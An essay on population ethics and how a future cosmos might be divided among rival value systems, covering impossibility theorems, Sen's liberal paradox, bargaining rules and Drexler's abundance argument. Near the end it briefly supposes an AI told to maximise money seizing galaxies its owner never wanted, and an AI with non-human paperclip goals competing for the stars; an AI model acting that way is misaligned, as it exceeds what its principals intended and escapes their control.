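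The requirement implies that utopia would have to be exactly right. Ajantaival imagines a paradise with any number of blissful lives, one of which contains a single tiny frustration. Other things being equal, minimalists should prefer that this paradise never existed, because in their view no amount of bliss makes up for the frustration.

Ajantaival points out in reply that minimalism isn't the only theory that can favor an end to life. If the happiness and suffering in some world cancel out exactly, a total utilitarian should prefer to end that world painlessly rather than let one more person prick a finger. But a total utilitarian reaches that result only when a world has no net value, while a minimalist reaches it in a near-perfect paradise.

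The minimalist's loss in that paradise may still be very small. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who compares a life with one frustrated preference to a full barrel of water from which someone takes a glass. The barrel is then only slightly less full than it could be.

"Slightly" is hard to express as a percentage on a minimalist view, because the best possible score is zero and no negative number is 99% of zero. Planners could instead measure upward from the worst feasible future. If an empty universe scores 0, a decent future −1 and the worst feasible future −1,000, the decent future lies 99.9% of the way from the worst to the best. Ajantaival quotes an FAQ on negative utilitarianism that makes the same comparison without numbers. It describes the difference between no future and a decent one as much smaller than the difference between a decent future and one that goes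 terribly wrong.

Häggström's objection that a tiny fraction can still be an enormous loss applies to a percentage like this. Ajantaival cites an experiment in which people preferred helping 225 of 300 lives to helping 230 of 920, although most agreed on reflection that they ought to help the larger number.

The same scores give minimalists a strong reason not to try to empty the universe. Suppose they could either accept the decent future or gamble on a plan that would empty the universe if it worked and bring about the dreadful future if it failed. The gamble would be worth taking only if the plan would fail less than once in a thousand times. Ajantaival gives several reasons to expect such plans to do harm. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. If all life on Earth ended, life might evolve again, or another civilisation might fill the galaxies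 with worse suffering than humans would have caused. Ajantaival therefore recommends near-absolute non-violence and cooperation with other value systems to prevent the worst outcomes.

These are good reasons to keep the peace, but minimalists would still regret any suffering that remained.

Total utilitarians could reduce that regret while giving up little of what they value. Suppose 10¹⁵ beings each have welfare 99, and they could reach 100 if someone created a billion beings in torment, each at −10,000. On the total view this would be an improvement, because the gain is 10¹⁵ and the torment subtracts only 10¹³. Ajantaival counts such results among the worst implications of views that let happiness offset suffering. But if the utilitarians refused to create the billion beings, they would still have 99% of their best score, and suffering-focused people would have a universe with no torment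 instead of one with a billion tormented lives.

Knutsson's view is harder to satisfy, because he holds that the best possible population size is zero, that adding beings never makes things better in itself, and that positive welfare doesn't exist. The last claim follows an old tradition, which includes the Epicureans, of understanding pleasure as the absence of pain and distress. If pleasure is only an absence, a universe of ecstatic beings is no better than an empty one.

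On welfare alone, a population with no suffering might tie with an empty world, since Knutsson says that the best outcome is the one with the least illbeing. But he also objects to creating beings because they face risks by existing, may harm others, and cannot consent to being created. The consent objection would apply even if they were perfectly happy. He might object less if the people now alive lived on without suffering and had no children. That would take something central from everyone who wants grandchildren, and sending those people to another galaxy wouldn't help, because he would object to their having children there too.

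### One ranking and many

The total view's best-known difficulty is that it implies the repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Many philosophers have looked for a theory that avoids this conclusion without implying something worse.

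The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems about why this is so hard. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents a simple one, which shows that no consistent ranking of all populations can meet four conditions, other things being equal:

- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
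- Dominance Addition: adding lives with positive welfare while raising everyone else's welfare does not make a population worse.
- Inequality Aversion: take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any group at the high level. For some larger group at the low level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the middle level instead.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

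Four worlds show the conflict. Suppose World 1 meets the Quality condition, and 10¹⁵ people make a large enough group for Inequality Aversion.

| World | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ten billion people at 100 |
| 2 | The same ten billion at 101, and 10¹⁵ more at 1 |
| 3 | As many people as in World 2, all at 2 |
| 4 | As many people as in World 2, all at 3 |

By Dominance Addition, World 2 is at least as good as World 1. By Inequality Aversion, World 3 is at least as good as World 2. By Egalitarian Dominance, World 4 is better than World 3, so World 4 is also better than World 1. But everyone in World 4 has very low welfare, so Quality makes World 1 at least as good as World 4, which is a contradiction.

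Each view avoids the contradiction by rejecting an assumption behind it. Total utilitarians reject Quality, because World 4 has about 3,000 times as much welfare as World 1. People who hold the average view reject Dominance Addition, because World 2 has a far lower average than World 1. Knutsson considers the problem a non-issue, because these worlds differ only in positive welfare, which he thinks doesn't exist. He also rejects four of Arrhenius's other theorems, because they assume that some people's gains in happiness can make up for someone else's suffering.

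Like Arrow's theorem, this one concerns a single ranking that covers every case, so it doesn't rule out a future at or near the top of several rankings. Suppose planners could also create World 5, with as many people as World 2, all at 101. It would beat the other four on both the total and the average view. But there might not be enough resources to support 10¹⁵ excellent lives.

If World 5 is not achievable, the conflict returns. The total view ranks World 4 first, while the average view ranks World 1 first. Planners then need a way to weigh the losses, and if they use one consistent ranking of all populations, they must break one of the four conditions.

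The theorem is also a problem for a single person who accepts all four conditions. Suppose she goes slightly further and thinks World 2 is better than World 1, World 3 better than World 2, World 4 better than World 3, and World 1 better than World 4. Whichever of these worlds the planners choose, she thinks another is better, so she always has something to mourn. She might have to revise her values before anyone could satisfy them.

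World 2 resembles a divided universe, with excellent lives near Earth and modest ones in the distance. Someone who wants equality could mourn the gap between the regions, even if neither group ever learned about the other. If planners revised the settlement over time, they might go from World 1 to World 2, then to World 3 and World 4, with a plausible reason for each step. By the end, they would have replaced ten billion excellent lives with a vast number of poor ones.

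Eckersley applied these theorems to computer systems that make important decisions about people's lives, such as those that allocate doctors' time. If such a system uses a single objective function to rank all outcomes, it must violate some of the ethical principles in the theorems. Learning the function from human judgements does not avoid this, because people's judgements about pairs of outcomes contain the same conflicts. Eckersley proposed that a system should sometimes treat two outcomes as incomparable, or assign a probability to each being better.

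He proved that at least two of the comparisons in such a cycle have to be uncertain. If a system is unsure only about Worlds 1 and 4, its other judgements still imply that World 4 is better than World 1, so it is not really unsure.

Uncertainty leaves open what to do next. Eckersley lists several options, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching harder for a clearly better action, and admits that none is ideal. Searching harder fits the no-loss requirement best, because it might lead to something like World 5.

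### The 2021 statement on the repugnant conclusion

If every acceptable theory had to avoid the repugnant conclusion, planners would have a reason to reject the total view altogether. In 2021, Zuber and 28 other philosophers, economists and demographers argued in a joint statement that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They agreed that other features of a theory matter too and may be decisive. Many plausible principles imply the conclusion, but the signatories saw this as no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They didn't endorse the conclusion, the total view or any population policy.

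They reached this position for different reasons. Some thought intuitions about the case were unreliable, because nobody can properly imagine such large numbers and people may picture themselves in the smaller population or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Some read the impossibility theorems as evidence that the conclusion is true. Others doubted that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning, or pointed out that such enormous populations may never be possible.

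Dean Spears, one of the 29, announced the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum (Spears 2021), where critics found it an odd thing to publish in a philosophy journal. One said it was neither quite a petition nor a research paper. Another thought it relied more on authority and social pressure than on argument. Spears replied that it takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in interdisciplinary fields such as climate research. Others defended it as a way to draw attention to old arguments that philosophers had neglected.

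The number of signatures is weak evidence about which theory is right, especially since the signatories disagreed about their reasons. Knutsson also thinks that the usual debate focuses on too mild an objection to the total view. The total view implies that a billion people in lifelong torment at welfare −1,000 and 10¹⁵ people at welfare 1 would be better than ten billion people at welfare 100. Philosophers call this kind of result the very repugnant conclusion. Someone could accept everything in the joint statement and still reject the total view because of this result.

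The statement also doesn't remove anyone's loss. People can hold an intuition deeply even if it is unreliable, and someone who finds a universe of barely worthwhile lives repugnant would mourn that future. Division could help if that person is troubled by losing the excellent lives, because total utilitarians could keep ten billion of those near Earth and create the barely worthwhile ones far away. It would not help someone who objects to the barely worthwhile lives themselves. That person has to hope that the utilitarians can produce more welfare in their galaxies from very happy beings than from barely happy ones.

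## Whose losses should count?

Most people can understand someone who would mourn a universe of barely worthwhile lives, but they have less sympathy for a sadist who would mourn a universe without torture. Taken literally, the no-loss requirement treats the two alike. Nardo claims that in a layered cosmos "no values mourn any loss", and defines values broadly enough to include the sadist's.

Nardo's essay sketches a future that might suit a sadist, as an example of how things could go wrong. In this "stratified dystopia", ordinary suffering continues near Earth, while regions further out contain enhanced biological torture, simulated hells and finally matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible. If every value system can reject a future that leaves it with a loss, a sadist who wants this dystopia can veto every future that anyone else could accept. Defenders of the requirement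 therefore have to ignore some losses.

### Hostile and meddlesome values

Utilitarians faced this problem first, because they add up satisfactions whatever their source. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority who find it very disagreeable even to know that a small minority is present. If the majority is large and prejudiced enough, driving the minority out increases total satisfaction.

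The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, since no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that the hatred needn't be so intense if there are enough persecutors and few enough victims. If expulsion takes 1,000 units of satisfaction from each victim and gives 1 unit to each member of the majority, it passes the utilitarian test whenever the majority is more than 1,000 times as large as the minority. Under the no-loss requirement, the size of each group makes no difference, so one victim can block the expulsion and one bigot can block every future that includes the minority.

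Chang also describes a case from Amartya Sen in which two policies differ in motive but have the same effect on welfare. Suppose, for example, that a poor man has a welfare of 4 and a rich man 10. A government could tax the rich man to help the poor one, or it could let the poor man torture the rich one for pleasure. If both policies leave the poor man at 8 and the rich man at 7, anyone who looks only at welfare must rate them equally good. Chang concludes that a liberal theory should give no weight to satisfying racist or malicious preferences.

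Harsanyi accepted a similar exclusion, despite his theorem about adding up scores. He thought utilitarians should ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people and gives no reason to help anyone harm them. A hostile person's other wishes would still count. This suits a requirement about values, since a sadist who loves gardening would keep his claim to a garden.

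People can do terrible things without malice. An inquisitor may torture heretics to save their souls, and a supremacist may sincerely believe that everyone is happier under his rule. Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences would not apply to either of them. It might also exclude a view that many people respect, that murderers deserve to suffer.

As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, which are about what people do or get themselves, from external preferences, which are about what others do or get. He argued that a society should ignore external preferences when distributing goods and opportunities, because otherwise it counts some people twice. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who don't swim support the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' wishes get extra weight.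 The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice, because the town still counts one preference for each person.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng similarly proposes ignoring people's concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious, except to the extent that it affects their own feelings.

These broader exclusions would remove most of the no-loss requirement, because most value systems are partly about what happens to others. They would rule out the sadist's claim, but also the claim of the woman who wants slavery to occur nowhere. If the distant galaxies stayed empty, total utilitarians would have no loss that counted, since the happiness they want there belongs to other beings. The pilgrims could ask for a river to worship at, but not for their great-grandchildren to worship there too.

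A defender might answer that planners can rule out slavery without considering the abolitionist's views, because the slaves' own wish to be free is reason enough. That reason applies to people who exist and can object, but it doesn't rule out designing servants who have no wish for freedom.

### Two readers and one book

Meddlesome preferences can cause trouble even when nobody is cruel. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) imagined two men and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude finds the novel disgusting and would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would rather Prude had to.

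| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose their society accepts two principles. Each man decides what he reads, and one outcome is better than another if both men prefer it.

1. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself. That choice is his, so "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
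2. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it. That choice is his, so "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
3. Both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so "Prude reads it" is better than "Lewd reads it".

Every outcome is now worse than another, so the society has no best choice.

No outcome meets the exact no-loss requirement here, because the two men have different first choices. Suppose each man scores his first choice at 100, his second at 60 and his last at 0. The largest shortfall is 40 if Prude reads the book and 100 in either of the other cases. Minimax regret, which makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, therefore has the odd result that Prude reads the book though he doesn't want to, and Lewd doesn't read it though he does want to. A liberal who thinks people should choose their own reading would mourn that outcome, and her view is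 also a value system. Sending the men to separate planets wouldn't help, because Prude minds Lewd reading the book anywhere.

If planners ignore what each man wants the other to read, the conflict disappears. Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't have to, so neither man loses anything by the preferences that still count.

Prude would still be upset, and planners would have to ignore many people like him. According to Econlib, what Sen calls "nosiness" is far from exceptional in a free society. Chang avoids the paradox by treating rights as alienable, meaning that people can give them up. Prude could then agree to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. But someone would have to check that Prude actually read the book and that Lewd didn't read another copy.

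Other versions of the paradox have been hard to resolve. Zamora Bonilla describes a 2019 proof by Hun Chung that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle under more sophisticated assumptions. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds the same kind of conflict in Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and doubts that republicans can easily escape it by assuming more convenient preferences. On Pettit's account, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, so a man who can read what he likes only because his neighbours happen not to be nosy isn't free.

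### Who decides what is reasonable?

Planners could also ignore people's motives and ask what a settlement would do to those who live under it. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defends compromise in general but argues that people should never make a rotten compromise, even for peace. He defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. One of his cases is the bargain over slavery in the United States Constitution, which held the states together but harmed enslaved people, who had no part in the negotiations.

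By this test, planners couldn't give slaveholders 0.01% of the galaxies, even if everyone else got nearly everything they wanted and the slaveholders would otherwise go to war. Planners would give no weight to a slaveholder's wish to keep his slaves, but they could still weigh his other wishes, such as keeping his language, his church and the hills he grew up in, like anyone else's.

But someone has to decide what is cruel or humiliating, and people with different values will disagree. Margalit's definition concerns the treatment of human beings. Someone who thinks factory farming is as bad as slavery would extend it to animals, and Knutsson, who objects to creating any being that cannot consent, might extend it to parenthood. Calling the excluded views "unreasonable" doesn't avoid the problem, because Scanlon and Rawls both include a moral idea of fair dealing in that word, and many respectable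 people in 1800 would have applied it to abolitionists rather than slaveholders.

Excluding a value system such as supremacism means using one morality to judge the others. A defender of the requirement that no value system be left with a loss to mourn can reply that it was never neutral, since a supremacist already denies that other people's losses matter as much as his own. She can keep the list of exclusions short, base it on grounds that very different traditions share, and let people with any of the remaining views judge the future by their own standards.

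She also has to give up part of her original claim. The slaveholders will mourn, so she can say only that the best future leaves no loss that anyone should have prevented. Supporters of almost any moral theory can say that about the future they favour. A total utilitarian could say it about a universe of hedonium, on the grounds that losing Earth was worth it. The more exclusions she adds, the closer her requirement comes to being only this weaker claim.

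### What people would want after reflection

Planners wouldn't need to judge the sadist if he would condemn his own values after thinking about them. Harsanyi moved in this direction by counting people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the more general theory that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it.

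One of Carlsmith's examples is Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and who wishes she didn't have that desire. An idealised Harriet would presumably be rid of it, without anyone else having to condemn it. But Carlsmith notes that her wish to be rid of it is also just a desire, and asks why it should take priority over the sadistic one. Other sadists have no such wish. Carlsmith accepts that a perfectly coherent being could probably devote itself to maximising suffering without making any mistake by its own standards.

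Idealisation is also hard to define. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would turn her into one too. If her idealised self has read everything, it is an egoist, but if she can refuse books that she expects to corrupt her, it may remain an altruist. She might call the change brainwashing before reading the novel, though afterwards she would call it insight. The order in which she reads could also affect the result, even if she eventually read every book.

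Whether the pilgrims would mourn the river could depend on the order in which they learn the facts. Suppose historians discover that the shrines' founding legend is a forgery. Some pilgrims learn this at once, then hear how much happiness the ships could create, and give up the river. Others spend ten years praying on its banks before learning either fact, and decide that its holiness never depended on the legend. Both groups now know the same things, but only the second would mourn the river. If the engineers could choose the order, they could choose whether the dam counted as a loss.

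The pilgrims might choose the method themselves, but they could disagree about it, or pick one that kept them permanently ignorant. Asking which method they would choose if they were idealised is circular. Carlsmith compares it to telling people who disagree about the best voting procedure to settle the matter with the best procedure. It also isn't enough for the idealised self to approve of the process that produced it, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

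A person's values may also differ in how much reflection they allow. Nardo's wish to protect family would be a reason to resist any process of reflection that disrupted it, while Nardo's exotic values would give less reason to resist. Using the same process for all values would therefore favour the exotic ones from the start.

As a partial reply, Carlsmith suggests that a person's possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot and still agree about some things, such as not torturing cats. A reader of the essay proposed idealising people in "little baby steps", with the person at each step approving the next, and Carlsmith thought this a reasonable version to defer to.

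Small steps of moral progress might still lead people to different values. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible, as judged from that position. A superintelligent Confucian who prized perfection and a superintelligent Taoist who prized self-expression might each examine the world and decide not to change. According to the essay, there are probably at least two endpoints: a form of negative utilitarianism on which there should be no life anywhere, and a view on which there should be a great deal of happy life. If so, reflection could make people disagree more than they do now.

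A cautious planner could start from the values people have now and drop only those that their holders would give up under nearly every method they trust. This would remove Harriet's sadism but keep the pilgrims' love of the river. It would also keep the cruelty of a sadist who is happy as he is, so planners would still need some moral test to exclude it.

### One view or several?

After deciding which views to admit, planners may have to count them. The exact requirement, that no view has a loss to mourn, doesn't depend on the count, because if a view has no loss, neither does any copy of it. But the count can matter a great deal when some view has to lose.

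Suppose hedonists and wilderness lovers each want all the galaxies, and each view's score is the share it gets. Then the hedonists say they are three schools of thought. The schools might have the same aims, so that one galaxy of bliss satisfies all three, or they might want such different kinds of bliss that each galaxy satisfies only one. The table shows the total share hedonists get when every school counts as a full value system.

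| Rule | One school | Three schools with the same aims | Three schools with different aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | every division ties | 100% | every division ties |
| Nash, starting from nothing | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Minimax regret | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Planners could count two views as one if both rank every feasible future in the same order. This rule would merge exact copies, but the schools could get around it by disagreeing about something trivial, such as the colour of the machines.

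It would be safer to fix the weight of a whole family of value systems. If hedonism has half the weight in Nash's formula and each of its three schools gets a sixth, hedonists receive 50% of the galaxies whether or not the schools really differ. A planner who is unsure about ethics could set these weights by her confidence in each family. A society could instead give each person one unit of weight to spread over everything they value, so that nobody would gain by inventing a new school. This approach also fits Nardo's observation that people hold several values to different degrees.

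But weighting by number of people gives small groups little protection. A thousand pilgrims in a population of ten billion would have a ten-millionth of the weight. Suppose everyone else wants the dam, the pilgrims score zero if it is built, and both sides score zero without a deal. Nash's rule would then guarantee that the pilgrims keep the river only if using another site lowered everyone else's score by no more than a ten-millionth of their best score. If it lowered their score by a thousandth, the pilgrims would get a one-in-10,000 chance of keeping the river.

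### Views that few people or nobody holds

This scheme would give no weight to a view with no living adherents. Whether that is a mistake depends on why someone wants a no-loss future. Someone who doubts their own values has reason to consider any plausible view, even one that nobody holds, but a duty to justify oneself to other people doesn't provide that reason.

If about 100 billion people have lived and died, there would be room to give each of them a fifth of a galaxy, with around 100 billion stars. But most of them cared about things on Earth. Worshippers of Zeus wanted sacrifices at his temple in Olympia. Builders could restore the temple, but hardly anyone alive could perform the rites sincerely. The dead also can't negotiate. Living pilgrims might accept a smaller shrine in return for something else, but nobody has clear authority to make such a trade for a vanished people.

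A defender could treat the claims of the dead somewhat like old wills, which courts honour within limits and trustees can sometimes adapt. She could also rely on living people to represent the dead, since anyone who cares about what the dead wanted can include that among their own values.

It is harder to decide whether to count a view with only one adherent. If planners ignored rare views, a majority could stop a minority's view from counting by reducing the minority's numbers. But if one adherent is enough, anyone who wants a particular mountain can invent a religion that needs it. Counting only the views people hold on a fixed date doesn't prevent this, because people who know the date in advance can invent a religion before then. Planners could ask for evidence that someone has made sacrifices to live by the view. Pilgrims who have walked for weeks to a filthy river could easily provide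 it, but the requirement would also exclude sincere people who converted only last month.

### Exaggerated grief

Even people with an old and genuine faith may gain by claiming to mourn more than they do. When the only options were the dam and another launch site, minimax regret chose the other site, because it left the utilitarians 20 points short while the dam left the pilgrims 30 short. If the utilitarians understate the other site's value to them by 20 points, their shortfall appears to be 40 and the rule picks the dam. The pilgrims can respond by claiming that the dam is worth nothing to them. Eventually each side rates everything except its favourite as worthless, and the planner can no longer tell which loss is worse.

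No voting rule solves this problem completely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that choose one outcome from the rankings people report, without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win and people may submit any ranking, then either one person always gets their favourite among those outcomes, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

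Defenders can point out that nobody has a reason to lie if one future really comes first for everyone and the rule picks it. People gain by lying only when their first choices differ, but that is when planners most need to know how much each side would mourn.

Planners can avoid the theorem by asking only what percentage of the region near Earth to use for building ships, provided each group likes a figure less the further it is from the group's ideal. Suppose five groups of equal size want 0%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%. If planners take the average, 29%, the last group can raise it to 31% by claiming to want 100%. If they take the middle figure, 10%, no group can gain by exaggerating. But the middle figure doesn't reflect how strongly each group feels. If the pilgrims are the group that wants 0%, their river could still be in the 10% used for ships.

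Another remedy is to give each group a fixed budget, say 100 points, to spend on everything it wants. Pilgrims who spent 90 on the river would then have only 10 left for other worlds. Groups could still bluff about what they meant to bid, but they wouldn't have enough points to treat everything as sacred. Points might also offend people less than offers of money, which angered many of the Israelis and Palestinians who refused to trade sacred values.

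A community that wanted a larger claim could teach its children to mourn more bitterly, and the children's grief would be sincere. In discussing the similar problem of expensive tastes, Dworkin argued that someone who deliberately acquires a taste for champagne has no right to more resources than people who are happy with beer. Planners could discount deliberately cultivated grief for the same reason, but they would have to distinguish it from an ordinary religious upbringing, which also teaches children what to mourn. For example, Jewish parents have taught their children to fast for the lost Temple for nearly two thousand years, clearly not as a bargaining tactic.

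## Could such a settlement be reached, and would it last?

Even if planners knew whose losses to count and could measure them honestly, powerful groups would have to accept the settlement. The group with the strongest fleet might expect to get more by fighting, and a group that accepts the settlement now might break it in a million years.

### Why abundance weakens the motive to fight

Drexler (2018) argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that people have less reason to fight over shares when they expect the total to grow enormously. He expects advanced AI to bring such growth and uses a thousandfold increase as his example.

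Suppose two parties each own half of everything. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. But if the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other is still 200 times as rich as before. Drexler pictures a world where the billionaires are still the richest and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

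Taking 90% also brings the greedy party little extra benefit if value follows the logarithm of resources, so that every doubling adds the same amount of value. Suppose a party that holds 1 unit can accept 1,000 units in a peaceful settlement, or try to seize 1,800 at the risk of staying at 1. Using natural logarithms, the settlement is worth about 6.91, a successful seizure about 7.50, and a failed one zero. The gamble has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 6.91/7.50, or about 92%, which means a risk of failure below about 8%. A party that values resources linearly would gamble at any risk below about 44%.

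The table shows the highest risk each party would accept. It adds a party whose values have a ceiling, so that n units are worth n/(n + 1) of the greatest possible value. It also adds two cases. In one, the total only doubles, so the party chooses between 2 units and a gamble for 3.6. In the other, a failed attempt leaves the party with 0.01 units.

| How value depends on resources | Total doubles | Total grows a thousandfold | Thousandfold growth, ruinous failure |
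|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 62% | 44% | 44% |
| Logarithmic | 46% | 8% | 5% |
| With a ceiling | 41% | 0.09% | 0.04% |

Growth makes the logarithmic party and the party with a ceiling much more peaceful. It has less effect on the linear party, which would still fight at a 44% risk of losing, however large the total became. So Drexler's argument works well for easygoing views, on which many futures are good enough, and much less well for views on which more resources are always better. Two linear parties of equal strength might still settle, because each would face a 50% risk of losing, but a linear party with a 60% chance of winning would fight.

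Each figure in the table also shows how much the party gives up by settling, as a share of the gap between its best outcome and what it would get if it fought and lost. The logarithmic party gives up 8%, so it fights only if its chance of losing is below 8%. The less a value system loses in a settlement, the less reason its holders have to fight, at least when the fight is over resources.

A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, suggests that logarithms may understate the effect. Someone with $100,000 a year would usually care much more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, but a logarithm treats the two gains as equal. The article adds that people need to decide on the whole expansion at once. On the figures above, a logarithmic party that looks ahead to thousandfold growth has a limit of 8%. If it considers ten doublings one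 at a time, as each arrives, its limit is 46% every time.

Drexler therefore wants people to prepare before the growth begins. They could draft agreements in unofficial talks, so that governments have a plan ready when events discredit their old policies. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. If one party got so far ahead that its risk of failure fell below 8%, it would do better by seizing what it could, even if its values were logarithmic.

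Abundance helps least with things nobody can produce more of. Drexler thinks fighting over the South China Sea would look absurd to people who expected great abundance. But a thousand times as much wealth wouldn't give the pilgrims a second holy river, and people can't all outrank one another. The later article acknowledges that the desire for power over others remains a problem. It also traces much of war to competition for resources, but predicts that the effects of that competition would continue even if the competition disappeared.

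Even the party that ends up 200 times as rich may have a lot to mourn. It would strongly prefer this future to the present, which is Drexler's standard, but if its values are linear, it still gets 90% less than the best it could have had.

### What trade between moral views needs

People who agree not to fight still have to find exchanges that leave everyone nearly satisfied. If only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, Forethought thinks humanity is most likely to reach one through this kind of trade and compromise, but only under the right conditions.

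People can trade on behalf of a moral view only if someone with resources holds it. Forethought considers cases where at least one person in a million, weighted by power, comes to hold the correct view and acts on it. Such a small group can achieve a lot if other people give up little by granting its wishes. For example, most people might not care about the welfare of digital minds, but if improving it took few resources, those who did care could pay the rest to do so.

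The parties also need to find each other, agree on terms easily and trust each other to keep them. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to help with all three. People could have enormous numbers of AI delegates searching for good exchanges, and AI might make contracts that nobody could break. With better advice, investors would disagree less often about what something will be worth, which might remove one reason for trade. But people would still differ in what they value, which is the main reason for moral trade.

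Binding commitments can also help extortionists. Forethought imagines that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

Much of what the pilgrims care about is in one valley, which makes them easy to satisfy but would also make them easy to threaten. Anyone who could poison the river could demand their galaxies in return for leaving it alone.

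Threats can also change the result of a bargaining rule even if nobody carries them out. Suppose two sides divide 100 units and both get nothing without a deal. Nash's rule gives each side 50. If one side can commit to an act that would leave the other 40 units worse off if the talks fail, without losing anything itself, Nash's rule gives 70 to the side that made the threat and 30 to its victim.

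If people carry out threats, those who weigh bad things heavily lose the most. Suppose 99% of all resources go to good uses and 1% to carrying out threats. Someone who gives good and bad equal weight would score this future at 98 out of 100, but someone who gives bad 100 times as much weight would score it at −1.

The table summarises Forethought's judgements about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future. The middle column covers the case where people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

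| View of value | With some executed threats | With no such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Has a ceiling; good and bad offset each other; bad has ordinary weight | Likely | Within reach |
| The same, but bad weighs heavily | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Has a ceiling; good and bad count separately | Unlikely | Within reach |
| No ceiling; bad has ordinary weight | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view combines unusually well with others | Unlikely |
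| No ceiling; bad weighs heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, but doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. These judgements are tentative. Forethought says it has not studied threats closely. It also says that other researchers publish little on the subject because their ideas might encourage people to make threats.

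Concentrated power can also prevent trade, because a view's supporters have nothing to offer if none of them holds power. Suppose one person in a thousand holds a certain view. If ten people chosen at random controlled the universe, there would be a 99% chance that none of them held it.

Early irreversible decisions could rule out the best futures before later generations had a chance to trade for them. People might also never choose deliberately, and leave competition to shape the future.

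But waiting could make people much harder to satisfy. Forethought points out that if people bargained now, those whose wants are easy to fill might get most of what they want. Once they were very rich, they might want ever more of whatever was left. An early settlement could therefore leave less to mourn by today's values, but more by the values people would develop later.

### How likely is a layered cosmos?

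Nardo arrives at the estimate of about 5% for stratified utopia by multiplying the probabilities of four premises.

| Premise | What it means | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the value systems that care about them most | 75% |
| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values dominate the division, with comparable influence | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | At that time, they still want different resources | 45% |
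| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% |

Nardo is most confident about efficient allocation because many processes could produce it. Distant galaxies could go to the people who want them through a market, negotiation, or the choices of a ruler who held both kinds of value. A powerful AI that acted on what humanity would want after reflection might divide them the same way. Nardo thinks even a war could have this result, since each side would use up its strength on the territory it cared about most.

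One reader of the essay could imagine people agreeing on such a division after long reflection, but expected any real war to end with one winner who took everything. Nardo allows for this outcome, since no process divides the cosmos if a single value system dominates.

The reader's objection is a good one, because Nardo's account of war only works if the two sides are similarly strong. A side that captures territory can use it to build more ships, so a small lead may grow. A winner with linear values would want the Milky Way too, even if it added only a twenty-billionth to the total. The losers' best protection would be to ensure that capturing the Milky Way would use up more resources than an average galaxy provides. Total utilitarians would then do better to leave it alone, unless they feared that its inhabitants would attack them later.

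Nardo argues that people with exotic values have more than their share of wealth, political power and influence over AI, which may make up for their small numbers. But developers might build an AI with goals that no human shares, such as making paperclips, and it would compete for the stars.

Resource compatibility could fail even if people continued to want little for themselves. Someone might tell an AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI might pursue galaxies its owner never wanted. People might also try to outrank each other by owning more stars. Nardo doubts this would matter much, because people show off wealth through the price of their possessions rather than their mass, and scarce land near Earth would cost far more than the same amount of land in a distant galaxy. Robin Hanson argues that long competition favours those who plan furthest ahead. If he is right, groups content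 with little could gradually lose their influence before anyone divides the galaxies.

The lowest estimate is for the settlement lasting. An AI that could make credible commitments might enforce the division, and defending a galaxy might be much easier than capturing one. But a group whose values changed might try to take what it had given up, and attack might be easier than defence.

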